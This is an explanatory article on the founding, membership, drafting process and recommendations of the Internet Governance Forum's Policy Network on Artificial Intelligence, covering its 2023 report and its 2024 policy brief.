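# The Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence: founding and aims

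## Why did the Internet Governance Forum create a policy network on AI?

The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) is an open working group of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations forum where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy. It began work in 2023. Its members meet online between the Forum's annual meetings and write reports and recommendations on how countries and organisations should govern AI. These texts are not binding, so the network's usefulness depends on who takes part and whether policymakers read them.

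### The Forum and its working groups

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit on digital development whose second phase took place in Tunis in 2005. The Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted there on 18 November, gave the UN Secretary-General a mandate to convene a new forum for "multistakeholder" dialogue, meaning dialogue open to business, the technical community, civil society and international organisations as well as states. The forum first met from 30 October to 2 November 2006, according to the IGF's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). Its original mandate was for five years. The UN renewed it for five more and then, in 2015, for ten, according to One World Trust's *How the IGF Has Worked So Far*. The next renewal therefore fell to the UN's 2025 review of the Summit (WSIS+20).

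The Forum takes no decisions. At the 2022 meeting, a participant asked for the IGF's plan of action. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, replied that the Forum is a platform for dialogue that develops no action plans but tries to convey messages to the bodies that do decide (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2022 Day 4 Main Session*, 2022). After an annual meeting, the Forum also publishes a document called the Messages, which summarises points that participants raised.

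A secretariat administered by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs does the Forum's staff work. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), whose members the Secretary-General appoints, plans the annual meeting's programme and decides which working groups go ahead each year. Since 2022, a Leadership Panel, also appointed by the Secretary-General, has helped the Forum with strategy.

Policy networks are one form of the IGF's "intersessional work", the work done between annual meetings, alongside Best Practice Forums, Dynamic Coalitions and the national, regional and youth versions of the IGF. Each policy network addresses one policy question under a one-year mandate, which the MAG can renew. At the start of 2023 the Forum had two, on internet fragmentation (the risk of the global internet splitting into parts) and on meaningful access. The minutes in the Internet Governance Forum's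 *IGF 2023 MAG Meeting II* (2023) record that the MAG extended the access network for a year and asked its leaders to consider what the activity could become if it had to stop being a policy network.

### The Addis Ababa meeting

The idea of a network on AI came up during a 90-minute main session on whether common principles for AI were possible. The session took place in Addis Ababa on 2 December 2022, the last day of the Forum's seventeenth annual meeting. The Forum's programme page, *IGF 2022 Main Session* (2022), lists speakers from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), the African Union's working group on AI, the European Commission, Meta and the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, as well as the incoming rector of the United Nations University.

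Schneider, the moderator, summed up the opening statements. He said that many principles already existed, mostly as "soft law" (guidance without legal force), but that they were hard to put into practice and to make compatible across borders. He also said that industrialised countries were driving most of the work.

The speakers disagreed about the remedy. Sally Radwan Golestan, who coordinated the African Union group, doubted that a single binding global agreement was realistic or even a good idea. She argued that a few countries dominate such negotiations, that the outcome is whatever nobody objects to, and that the process takes so long that the result may be out of date before it appears. She preferred to start with regional agreements that had defined "interfaces" between them. A speaker from Brazil objected to this scepticism and pointed to climate change, where countries had needed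 to agree on a multinational regime. Karine Perset of the OECD wanted interoperability, meaning that countries could have different rules as long as people used the same words for the same things.

An audience member then asked what the IGF itself could add. Adam Peake, a MAG member, suggested the Forum could host a yearly review of principles, and Schneider later proposed setting aside half a day or a day for this at every annual meeting. Jorge Cancio, speaking for the Swiss government, wanted to go further and set up a policy network, which could work on interoperability and on avoiding discrimination against people from the Global South (the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, that have little voice in AI policy). He added that the Forum would probably choose its policy networks in January. Perset liked the yearly review but warned that it would need tools and metrics.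 Radwan Golestan thought plenty of other forums already discussed implementation and a regular survey of the available tools would be more useful.

One sentence in the network's later texts combines these suggestions. It proposes the IGF as a platform for developing cooperation mechanisms on AI, and a policy network "in order to review the implementation of different principles with appropriate tools and metrics". Peake and Schneider had suggested the review, Cancio the network, and Perset the tools and metrics.

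The network has quoted this sentence ever since as a conclusion of the Addis Ababa Messages, including on its current page, *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI)*. But the sentence does not appear in the AI chapter of the final *Addis Ababa IGF Messages* (2022), or in the AI chapter of the draft that the Internet Governance Forum opened for public comment until 6 January 2023. The earliest document to quote it, the Forum's *Proposal for an IGF 2023-2024 Policy Network*, attributes it to the "draft Addis Messages". The same proposal takes from the Messages a line about AI being "truly human-centered, reflecting the voices of all", which is also absent from both AI chapters. Most likely, the sentence was in an earlier draft and editors removed it before the consultation. The renewal proposal, *Proposal for an IGF 2024 Policy Network*, still includes the word "draft", but the network's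 public accounts mostly leave it out.

The transcript records one government official, Cancio, proposing the network and the moderator adopting the suggestion in his summing-up. The European Commission's speaker then backed networks of experts in general terms, and nobody objected. This is limited evidence for the network's description of itself as having emerged at the request of the IGF community.

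### From proposal to first meeting

The MAG took the matter up on 17 January 2023. Its minutes, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 MAG Meeting I* (2023), mention that a proposal from the Swiss government "may be forthcoming" and record a request for all ideas in writing within a week. The network's 2023 report dates the written proposal to February and attributes it to the MAG. Swiss influence is still visible in one of the proposal's topics, how much control citizens should have over the data sets used for AI, which Cancio had raised in Addis Ababa as "digital self-determination".

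The drafters wanted the network to become "the institutional home for global policy research, debate and recommendations" on AI, over a two-year cycle. In the first year it would write a report for the 2023 annual meeting, compile a document of ethical principles and good practice, and hold webinars. In the second it would develop shared principles on AI governance, with advice on how to implement them. The drafters also wanted people from the Global South to have a fair number of seats, funding to help them attend, and the chance to put items on the agenda. The proposal does not explain how the network could serve as an institutional home when the MAG reconsiders the format every year.

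By then the final Messages were already in circulation. Hfaiedh had sent the report containing them to African members of a civil society group on 8 February (Hfaiedh, 2023, *the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2022 Summary Report*). On 28 February the MAG approved the network for one year, 2023, rather than two, on the condition that its subject matter shift to "encompass more emphasis on AI ethics".

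The MAG treated the network as an existing body when it met in Vienna in the second week of March. The summary of that meeting, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2023), includes a plan for a call between the network and a Dynamic Coalition on internet standards and security, which already had its own working group on AI. On 22 March the secretariat sent a public invitation that described the work as "inaugurated this year" and asked anyone interested to join the network's mailing list. Moreira (2023) forwarded it the same day to the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition's mailing list as *Invitation to Join the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence!*.

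The Multistakeholder Working Group, the network's group of experts, then held its first meeting on 23 May, for an hour on Zoom. According to *IGF Policy Network on AI (PNAI) Multistakeholder Working Group, meeting 1* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023), participants heard a presentation of the year's work plan and discussed six possible topics, all from the earlier proposal. They added others, including sustainability, race and the ethics of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and the experts cautioned against taking on more than they could finish in the coming months.

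This sequence explains why sources give different starting dates. If the starting point is the MAG's decision or the secretariat's invitation, the network existed by March. Its first report, the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023), says the network was "launched in May 2023", the month of its first meeting and work plan. The 2025 brief gives only the year.

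### The reasons its founders gave

The February proposal draws on *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's 2021 report on the future of the UN. He had proposed a Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024, and had asked for advice on AI from beyond governments. The drafters saw the network as the place to collect that advice. The public consultation on the Compact was due to close at the end of March 2023, so a comment left in the text of the proposal suggests bringing the second year's principles and recommendations forward to 2023.

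In its October 2023 report, the network also supported its case with the UN Secretary-General's 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which had found a gap in international coordination on AI and a lack of representation in the coordination that existed. The *Roadmap* is also the source of the network's best-known figure, a count of more than 160 sets of AI principles from organisations, countries and international bodies. The network complained that no common platform brought them together.

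The initiatives were not as scattered as the network claimed. At the Addis Ababa session, Perset had described the OECD's online observatory, which then held the national AI policies of 69 countries, and a joint website that the OECD ran with eight other intergovernmental organisations. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had its own recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries had adopted. But these arrangements did not offer a standing discussion that anyone could join without belonging to a government or being invited as an expert, and the IGF was well placed to provide one. The network also pointed to the Forum's two decades of practice and its more than 155 national and regional initiatives.

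The network's argument about the Global South is stronger and better supported. It cited a 2019 study in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich examined 84 documents on AI ethics. Most came from rich countries, especially the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The network acknowledged that the 2019 sample no longer reflected the field in 2023, but argued that the imbalance remained. It also cited 2022 research by Derechos Digitales, which found that Latin American governments had involved the public very little in drafting national AI strategies, and had involved women and the groups most exposed to the technology least of all. The imbalance therefore exists within countries as well as between them, and including a government in international discussions does not correct it.

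The network contrasted this absence with what the same countries contribute to AI: minerals for the hardware, energy for data centres, data, and the workers who label it. If they have no part in writing the rules, their priorities are left out of the discussion. Tshilidzi Marwala, the incoming United Nations University rector, had given a technical example in Addis Ababa. He said that most AI models assume nearly complete data, while missing data is common in Africa, and that some systems fail to recognise African faces because so few are in the data. The network admitted that the IGF had a similar problem. People from poorer countries often lack the money to travel and the internet connection to take part online, and most of the discussion is in English.

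### What the network set out to do

The work plan of May 2023, which the Internet Governance Forum (2023) published, has five goals:

1. Focus on AI and related aspects of data governance.
2. Learn from and promote AI governance frameworks, principles and policies developed in and for the "Majority World", another term for the Global South, and "non-latinate languages".
3. Bring the IGF's community together, and gather and synthesise what it knows about the subject.
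4. Create focused conversations and clear messages through a systematic approach.
5. Build on earlier discussions and contribute to the global debate on AI policy.

The second goal was almost certainly miscopied in later documents. In the February proposal, the drafters complained that most frameworks came from the Global North and were in English "or in other latinate languages", so they plainly meant "non-latinate". The October 2023 report gives the goal once with "Latinate languages" and, a few pages later, with "non-latinate languages". The 2025 brief has only "Latinate". Read literally, that would have the network promote the frameworks it considered over-represented. The original wording was also somewhat inexact, since English is a Germanic language, while Spanish and Portuguese, the main languages of Latin America, descend from Latin.

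The plan was more modest than the proposal made three months earlier. It called for one report of 20 to 40 pages with a few short case studies, ten online meetings between May and December, and some webinars at the end of the year. It dropped the phrase "institutional home", which reappeared as a goal in a later IGF presentation, along with the reserved seats and financial aid. The remaining provisions for the Global South were a Global South perspective in the report, an open mailing list, and outreach through regional IGFs. The MAG had asked for more on ethics, but the timetable gave the subject only one meeting, in November, after the report was due. However, the proposed topics of bias and gender also involve ethics.

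None of the plan's five goals involves the task in the Addis Ababa sentence, reviewing how principles are implemented, and the plan provides no tools or metrics for it. Such a review would require someone to choose the principles, find out which governments and companies have acted on them, and measure the results in a way that allows comparison from year to year. The network chose instead to gather its members' knowledge and write recommendations, which volunteers could do between May and October. A review would have been a much larger job, and perhaps a redundant one if Radwan Golestan was right that other forums were already dealing with implementation. It would, however, have produced a record of whether anyone was following the principles, which few of those 160 sets had.

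## Who takes part, and how are its positions written?

Anyone can join the network by subscribing to its mailing list. Six weeks after the first meeting, the list had 183 subscribers, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2023) of 4 July. Subscribers are invited to online meetings, held about once a month for part of the year, and can comment on drafts or help write them. The Multistakeholder Working Group is supposed to turn the views of this wider community into reports and submissions.

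The facilitators are MAG members who host the meetings and take the network's proposals back to the MAG. Amrita Choudhury, of the Internet Society's Delhi chapter, and Audace Niyonkuru, who heads the Rwandan organisation Digital Umuganda, served from the start. Xiao Zhang had joined them by 7 May 2025, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2025) of that day's meeting. By July 2026 the Internet Governance Forum's page *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* listed only Niyonkuru and a newcomer, Rajendra Pratap Gupta.

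The IGF secretariat hires a consultant to do much of the daily work. Maikki Sipinen held this job from 2023 to 2025. She circulated drafts, collected comments, connected volunteers with one another and edited the 2023 and 2025 reports.

### The working group and the people around it

The Internet Governance Forum's *Members of the PNAI Multistakeholder Working Group* listed 23 people in May 2024. The public officials came from the Swiss and Rwandan governments, Italy's digital agency and the communications regulator of the Republic of the Congo. Two people worked for the OECD and one for the French development agency. Microsoft and ACT, a trade association for app developers, each had a representative. Most of the rest came from non-profit groups and research centres, including the Mozilla Foundation, Derechos Digitales, InternetLab in Brazil and the Centre for Communication Governance in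 Delhi. About half of the 23 worked for organisations in Africa, Asia or Latin America, a far larger share than the network had found among the people who wrote existing AI principles.

The network's page describes the group as balanced by stakeholder type, gender and region. This is generous on stakeholder type, since at most four of the 23 came from business and none came from trade unions, although labour was one of the network's topics for 2024. There were also no officials from the United States or China. Nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and Microsoft's representative worked on UN affairs. Hu Zhengkun's entry has no affiliation, but the October 2023 report gives it as SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. The group therefore had little inside knowledge of how companies build the largest models or which rules those companies would accept, but it was also fairly free of pressure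 from them.

People outside the group also help write its positions. The Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening multistakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023) lists 38 authors, only 14 of whom are on the group's list of 23. Two of the five drafting team leaders, Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University and the independent Colombian researcher Umut Pajaro Velasquez, are not on it. Nine of the authors worked for intergovernmental organisations. Staff of the OECD and UNESCO, which both have their own AI principles, helped write the chapter on making different AI rules compatible.

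The Forum publishes a summary of each meeting with the names that appeared in the Zoom call. These are the totals for seven meetings:

| Meeting | People listed |
|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | 58 |
| 4 July 2023 | 72 |
| 18 July 2023 | 64 |
| 6 September 2023 | 60 |
| 26 September 2023 | 43 |
| 24 April 2024 | 55 |
| 29 September 2025 | 32 |

The totals include organisers and guest speakers but exclude people who contributed only in writing. The last two meetings were called working group meetings but were open to the whole network, so the distinction between working group and network meetings had largely disappeared in practice.

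Turnover was high. Of the 23 people on the May 2024 list, 17 attended in June 2023, six in April 2024, and only Choudhury in September 2025, although the membership may have changed by then. Six people attended both the June 2023 and September 2025 meetings, including Choudhury and Sipinen. This is normal for voluntary work, but it means that a different set of people produces each year's text.

### How the network wrote its first report

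The 2023 report is the best-documented example of the process. The Internet Governance Forum's *Meeting summary* (2023) lists six topics under consideration at the first meeting: bias in training data, community or citizen control of data sets, cross-border issues, gender, under-resourced languages, and the perspective of the Global South. An online whiteboard stayed open for further ideas until 31 May, and a team of volunteers then narrowed the list.

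By 22 June the volunteers had an outline with three themes: interoperability of AI governance, gender and race, and the environment. The Global South became a perspective for the whole report, and under-resourced languages were no longer a separate topic. Participants had added race and the environment in May, which is good evidence that an open discussion could change the agenda. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2023) of the June meeting, the organisers then invited everyone present to sign up for one of three drafting teams.

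The teams started writing after the 18 July meeting, in online documents where anyone could suggest changes. Slides from the August meeting, published by the Internet Governance Forum, repeat that invitation and give 7 September as the deadline for chapters, which left volunteers about seven weeks to write the main text.

Outside speakers supplied some material. On 4 July two UNESCO officials, Prateek Sibal and Gustavo Fonseca Ribeiro, spoke about interoperability. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI then demonstrated ways to measure and remove bias in AI, and recommended that policymakers consider making such correction compulsory. At the next meeting, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2023) of 18 July, a Japanese official described the G7's plan to make tools for trustworthy AI work together. Celine Caira of the OECD compared frameworks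 for managing AI risk, which differed mostly in how they handled governance. Some participants argued that regulation should address harmful behaviour rather than restrict specific technologies. Vint Cerf, who chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel, urged the network to produce something people could act on.

Later speakers had much less chance to influence the text. On 6 September, Arshin Adib-Moghaddam of SOAS, a London university, linked racism in today's algorithms to the history of the Enlightenment, and two officials from the UN Development Programme described their work with governments on national AI strategies. The chapters were due the next day, and the one on interoperability was already complete, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2023) of that meeting. Speakers from the African Center for AI and Digital Technology and The Future Society, an AI governance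 organisation, spoke on 26 September, when the full draft was already out for public comment.

The organisers had planned the consultation for 12 to 19 September, but it opened only on the 19th, with a deadline of 27 September. The Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2023) of the 26 September meeting records a decision to extend the deadline by two days. The annual meeting in Kyoto began on 8 October, so the editors had little more than a week to deal with the comments.

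### What the consultation changed

The draft and some of the comments are still online in the Internet Governance Forum's *Consultation* (2023), so readers can compare them with the final text. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales sent detailed edits to the introduction on 29 September. She objected to sweeping statements about AI's benefits that did not reflect conditions in the Global South, and she wanted the text to be based more firmly on human rights.

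The editors accepted some of this. They changed the statement that AI "is" an essential tool for tackling global challenges to say that it "can be" one, as Venturini had proposed. A sentence in the final report on AI's environmental impact closely follows her wording but omits her reference to mining. She also pointed out that the network could not claim to "contribute to" the Global Digital Compact after the period for contributions had closed. The final report more accurately describes the network as contributing to "the discussion on the topics of" the Compact.

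The editors turned down Venturini's larger requests. They kept the OECD's definition of AI, though she wanted one based on UNESCO's recommendation, which she considered more representative. They also kept the aim of guiding AI in a "responsible direction", where she had asked for respect for human rights. The consultation made the wording more careful but left the main positions unchanged, at least in the introduction. Venturini was also on the working group's list and helped write the interoperability chapter, so her edits are weak evidence of how much influence people outside the network had. One comment from outside the network, by Faheem Soomro, called for AI to be added to school curricula and for governments to agree on regulation.

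The report's account of its method is weak evidence on this point, because the draft already contained the sentence about finalising the report "based on the consultation input" before anyone had commented.

In 2024 the network added a step. Four sub-groups wrote discussion papers on their topics, and the organisers planned to summarise these in a policy brief and then consult the public, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2024) of 24 April. When a participant asked what the topics had to do with internet governance, the organisers replied that the community had chosen them in an open process and that the IGF's mandate had widened.

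### Who approves a submission

The network also sends short texts to UN consultations, and at first its members did not know who had to approve them. In *Next Steps for PNAI*, a mailing-list exchange from January 2024, Chin (2024) suggested responding to the interim report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group appointed by the UN Secretary-General, before the 31 March deadline. Shamira Ahmed, who had led the environment chapter, asked whether the MAG had to approve this or whether members could organise it themselves. Chin thought that they needed no further permission once the MAG had accepted the network's annual work plan. Choudhury settled the question on 30 January, saying that members could start drafting but had to send the text to the MAG and the secretariat for comments before submitting it.

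The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Input to the UN AI Advisory Body* (2024) describes itself as a multistakeholder submission "drafted under" the network. This careful wording does not imply that every member agreed.

The Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2025) of 29 September sets out a clearer rule. Any consultation response in the network's name should go to the mailing list for comments and be discussed at a working group meeting. The rule does not require a vote or a minimum number of supporters. Members may still have little time to object. At the 29 September meeting, the organisers announced a response to the draft outcome of the WSIS+20 review and gave members less than four days to comment. Comments were due by 9:00 UTC on 3 October, and the response was to be submitted later that day.

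### One year at a time

Each renewal of the network's one-year mandate takes up part of the year it covers. In November 2023 members began drafting a proposal for 2024. Chin complained that the draft reused much of the previous year's text and still quoted the messages from Addis Ababa instead of those from Kyoto. Niyonkuru sent a revised version to the MAG in December, but the MAG had a full agenda and made no decision. He announced the renewal on 19 January 2024. The secretariat still had to appoint a consultant, so members arranged their own meetings by online poll, and the working group did not meet until 24 April.

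The delay was longer in 2026. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026) left the choice of facilitators to a MAG meeting in Nairobi in late June. In July, the network's page still described the year's work as "launching soon".

The network also has no dedicated budget to carry out its recommendations. According to the Internet Governance Forum's 2025 brief, the network makes its case for money or a permanent mandate by publishing recommendations. Its reports do not commit the UN either. They carry UN branding, and a secretariat consultant edits them, but they include a disclaimer that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the UN Secretariat.

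Participation is free, but some people cannot take part on equal terms. In 2023 the network admitted that money, connectivity and language were barriers. In the Internet Governance Forum's *PNAI Submission* (2026), it added limited technical expertise and restricted access to data and policy discussions. It argued that participation is often "consultative rather than influential" as a result.

Meeting times are another obstacle. In May 2023 the organisers promised to take different time zones into account, but all seven meetings in the table started between 12:30 and 14:00 UTC. That is convenient in Europe and Africa, but it is late evening in East Asia and the middle of the night in the Pacific island states.

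### What "multistakeholder" agreement can mean

A "multistakeholder recommendation" from the network cannot show that governments, companies and civil society agree on it, because participants choose themselves and do not bind their employers. A Swiss official helped lead the chapter on gender and race, for example, but this did not make the chapter Swiss policy. The summaries of the June, July and September 2023 meetings record no votes. At most, the process shows that anyone could comment on a draft and that no participant objected strongly enough to stop it. The lack of objection is weak evidence of agreement, because people who disagree with a non-binding text can ignore it. An AI company that disliked a proposal on liability would have little reason to spend months arguing against it on a mailing list.

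The network still has a reasonable case for openness. In the 2025 brief it argues that, because no single type of organisation leads it, it can choose bolder topics, let different views coexist and take up issues that more formal bodies neglect. It also claims to bring in knowledge of local conditions that global discussions miss. The renewal proposal for 2024, which the Internet Governance Forum published, quotes a similar argument from the Kyoto meeting that discussions open to all are needed as a counterweight to selected expert groups.

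This argument supports treating the network as a source of ideas and criticism more than as a measure of support. Open participation put race and the environment on the agenda in 2023, and Venturini's comments corrected an overstatement. Neither result required the participants to be representative. To claim that the Global South or the technical community supports a recommendation, the network would need representative participants and would need to know much more about who contributes. The 2025 brief recommends publishing yearly figures on active contributors so that members can see whether one region or group has begun to dominate.

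## What have its working tracks recommended?

Most of the network's recommendations are in two documents, a report from October 2023 and a policy brief from December 2024. Each working track covers one theme for the year and has its own drafting team, which wrote one chapter.

### Interoperability in 2023

By 2023 governments were regulating AI in quite different ways. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, China had already issued binding rules, and Brazil and Canada had proposed laws. The interoperability team asked how these efforts could work together without becoming identical. In the October report, which the Internet Governance Forum published, the team defined interoperability as a framework with three parts:

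1. the tools, measures and mechanisms that guide the development of AI
2. the interactions and connections between stakeholders
3. agreed ways to communicate and cooperate

The team agreed on this wording by consensus. It describes what cooperation needs more than what cooperation should achieve. An annex quotes the OECD's definition for privacy law, which is the ability of different legal regimes to work together so that data can cross borders with consistent protection. That definition can be tested by checking whether a company may lawfully move the data, but the network's definition offers no comparable test. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, the think-tank group that advised the G20 in 2024, cites the network's definition in a footnote.

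The team then proposed eight steps:

| Aim | Steps | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the problem | Define which issues need a global answer | Not stated |
| Align laws | Strengthen legislative cooperation and avoid needless regional differences | National regulators |
| Build capacity | Invest in governance research; train stakeholders; pass on proven practices to regions with less developed policies | Research institutes, NGOs and companies for the research; otherwise not stated |
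| Connect forums | Link regional multistakeholder initiatives; support the IGF and the network itself | Not stated |
| Check progress | Monitor and evaluate progress towards policy goals | Not stated |

Most of this is hard to disagree with, which is a weakness in advice to policymakers. Elsewhere in the chapter, the team was more pointed and warned against letting companies dominate the writing or enforcement of rules, but it did not turn that warning into a recommended step.

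### Gender and race

The gender and race team argued that AI systems pick up existing inequalities from their data and designers, and can amplify them while appearing neutral. It reported that facial analysis systems guessed gender incorrectly for 35% of Black women and 1% of white men. The team connected such errors with policing, citing the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after software misidentified him as a burglar.

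A case from Brazil is more instructive because the results were mixed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used an algorithm to decide who received emergency aid. People applied through a mobile app, and the system checked their details against government databases with no human involved. The databases were out of date, so many people who needed help did not get it. They had no administrative appeal and had to go to court, where the state could not offer enough legal assistance. Yet the system reached a large part of the population faster than officials could have, and research suggests the first rounds of payments raised the incomes of very vulnerable people.

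The team made ten recommendations, including regular audits for bias, better datasets, compulsory human rights assessments for risky uses, and representatives of affected communities on company committees and oversight bodies. It insisted most firmly that governments should have a duty to assess impacts and collect data on racial discrimination in AI, because a voluntary approach was not enough. The Brazilian case suggests another remedy, a quick human review of automated refusals, which is not on the list. The team also argued that companies would not spend money on reducing bias without economic pressure, but it proposed no fines or other penalties.

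### The environment

The environment team wrote about the "twin transition", the simultaneous shift to a greener and more digital economy. It argued that countries in the Global South could suffer the harms of AI, including those from emissions and mining, without the data, infrastructure and skills to gain much from it. It mainly recommended better data governance, meaning rules on how people collect, share and protect environmental data.

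The team supported this with two case studies. In southern Malawi, researchers applied machine learning to household surveys to predict food shortages and direct aid to vulnerable families. The best predictors were a household's location and how well off its members said they were. The second case study covered precision farming, in which AI helps farmers decide how much water and fertiliser to use. The team warned that this could favour large single-crop farms and tie small farmers to unfavourable deals with technology firms.

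The case study on climate disasters covers two Indian government apps. India Quake sends alerts about earthquakes, which are not climate disasters, and Sagar Vani gives people at sea weather and wave forecasts. The team described the apps' features but gave no figures on their use or accuracy, and wrote little about what AI does in them. The team's claim that the projects had made "a significant impact" on climate efforts therefore has little support.

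The team made 15 recommendations in four groups: fair access to environmental data, finance and training for the Global South, a larger role for women and marginalised communities, and a smaller environmental footprint for AI. The most concrete was mandatory monitoring and reporting of AI's environmental impact. Others were very broad, such as a "decolonial" approach to data and investment that corrects power imbalances left by colonialism. The team explained only loosely what a finance ministry should do differently under this approach.

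### The Kyoto session

The network presented the report at the Kyoto meeting. The two written accounts of the session both need some caution. Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was machine-generated from the recording, and the publisher warns that it may contain errors. It gets the network's name wrong in two ways and includes an example about AI training in Finland, attributed to the report, that the report does not contain. The official record, the Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has the correct name and omits the Finland example. But its rapporteurs also used Digital Watch's tool, so agreement between the accounts is weak confirmation.

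According to the official record, speakers differed on how firm the rules should be. Nobuhisa Nishigata of the Japanese government described the G7's discussions of a private-sector code of conduct and wanted governments to keep some flexibility. Sarayu Natarajan, founder of the Aapti Institute, wanted concrete legal protections against disinformation. Xing Li of Tsinghua University asked that academics and engineers have room to experiment.

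Owen Larter of Microsoft pointed to a conflict between openness and security. Open-source development spreads the benefits of AI, but people can misuse an advanced model if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Larter proposed making the technology widely available without releasing sensitive weights. This would also leave control with the companies that own the models.

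José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira of LAPIN, a Brazilian research group, linked deaths among delivery drivers to pressure from the platforms they worked for. He also warned that geopolitical competition could produce a race to the bottom in AI governance. Digital Watch also reports that Brazilian civil society was campaigning to ban certain systems, which the official record omits. Both accounts summarize each speaker's position in turn, so they show where people differed but include little direct debate.

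The session produced two calls to action. One was for more accountability across the AI value chain and for evaluations of AI-generated content. The other was for a public-private initiative on AI literacy for everyone, including children. The literacy initiative is not among the report's 33 recommendations, where education mainly means training for stakeholders and local AI specialists.

### What changed in 2024

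After a consultation in October 2023, members planned three topics for 2024, according to the renewal proposal published by the Internet Governance Forum. The list later grew to four. In its December 2024 brief, *The AI Governance We Want*, the network kept interoperability and the environment, added liability and labour, and dropped gender and race as a track. The other chapters still discussed bias, for example in lending algorithms that disadvantage women and rural borrowers.

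Liability, meaning legal and financial responsibility for harm, creates the economic pressure that the gender and race team had found missing. The liability team argued that it also has an advantage over audits, which look for kinds of harm specified in advance. A court can award damages for a harm no regulator foresaw, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent it. The team credited liability with encouraging seatbelts, airbags and allergen labels.

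AI makes this harder. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a treatable disease because of bias in its training data. The hospital, the maker of the medical application and the developer of the underlying model can each blame the others, and the patient may be unable to find out how the system reached its answer. Under strict liability, which is common in product law, the patient would still have to prove a defect, but not negligence.

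The team compared 15 jurisdictions and found most at an early stage. The EU had gone furthest, by extending its product liability rules to software and easing the burden of proof on victims. Brazil's draft law would make suppliers and operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, and would presume fault for other systems. A South Korean bill would exempt harm that nobody could have anticipated given the state of science. The team did not comment on this exemption, which undercuts its main argument because unforeseen harms are the ones liability is supposed to cover.

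Its four recommendations were:

- a global task force to develop shared liability principles and explore an international framework
- the use of technical standards, such as those of the standards bodies IEEE and ISO, in liability rules
- a study of the "chain of responsibility" in Australian heavy-vehicle law, under which each party must ensure that the next can meet safety standards
- legal and technical training for poorer countries, along with investment in digital infrastructure

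Citizen Digital's *IGF summit closes with call* covered the task force. The team chose not to endorse a liability regime, so a legislator choosing between strict liability and negligence will find a useful survey but no recommendation.

According to Digital Watch's *Main Session*, the network discussed the brief in Riyadh on 17 December 2024 with a panel that included Muta Asguni, a Saudi assistant deputy minister. Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change called for liability rules that cover all levels of AI deployment. The Internet Governance Forum's *AI Governance We Want* (2024), the network's own account, also says that trade secrets can hinder transparency. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold information that a court would need to decide who was at fault.

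The environment team shifted its attention from how AI can help the climate to how generative AI harms it. It examined six stages of the value chain: hardware, cloud platforms, foundation models (large models that other products build on), hubs where developers store and manage models, applications, and services. It argued that policymakers focus too narrowly on energy efficiency and neglect mining, water use, toxic waste from chip factories, and discarded equipment.

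Some of its evidence is strong, such as the 48% rise in Google's emissions between 2019 and 2023. Other figures are less useful. The team cited 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, but this covers all electronics without showing AI's share. It also applied a 2019 estimate of training emissions to GPT-3, which OpenAI did not release until 2020.

The team's best proposal was for governments and international organisations to create standard metrics for the whole chain, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide per hour of computation. Developers publish too little data for outsiders to calculate many of these figures, so the metrics would work only if disclosure were compulsory. The 2023 team had asked for mandatory reporting, but the 2024 recommendations do not repeat that request. They include development aid for sustainable AI infrastructure and the reuse and recycling of hardware.

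The labour team expected AI to raise productivity and create some jobs, but also to displace workers, monitor them in real time and screen job applications. Its most practical recommendation was that committees with equal numbers of workers and managers should oversee AI in each organisation. It also recommended that workers help design and test the systems they would use, and that uniform standards be set for tracking AI's effects on employment. The team called for "workers-led" governance, but none of its 13 listed authors gave a trade union as their affiliation.

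### Did the interoperability advice become more specific?

The 2024 interoperability team included laws, policies, codes and standards in its definition and asked how they could work together to become more effective. It then divided the subject into law, technical standards, and data and privacy. This is easier to use than the 2023 definition, because a legislator, an engineer and a privacy regulator can each find the part that concerns them. The team's selected recommendations compare with the earlier steps as follows:

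| Question | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a global answer? | Define and agree on the issues | Decide which issues need a global answer and which do not |
| How should laws fit together? | Strengthen legislative cooperation | Use shared principles in international agreements and common categories of AI risk |
| How can people find conflicts between rules? | No specific method | Simulate AI deployments under several countries' rules before release |
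| How should countries share data? | Not among the eight steps | Create a framework for sharing training data and an international data commons for research |
| Who should connect the regions? | Not stated | The UN, together with regional bodies |
| Where should follow-up take place? | No body named for monitoring | The IGF, for discussion of the Global Digital Compact |

The advice became more specific about what to do. For example, a developer could use the simulations to discover that two countries' rules conflict before releasing a product in both. The team was also more open about conflicts between global cooperation and national autonomy, and between binding and voluntary standards.

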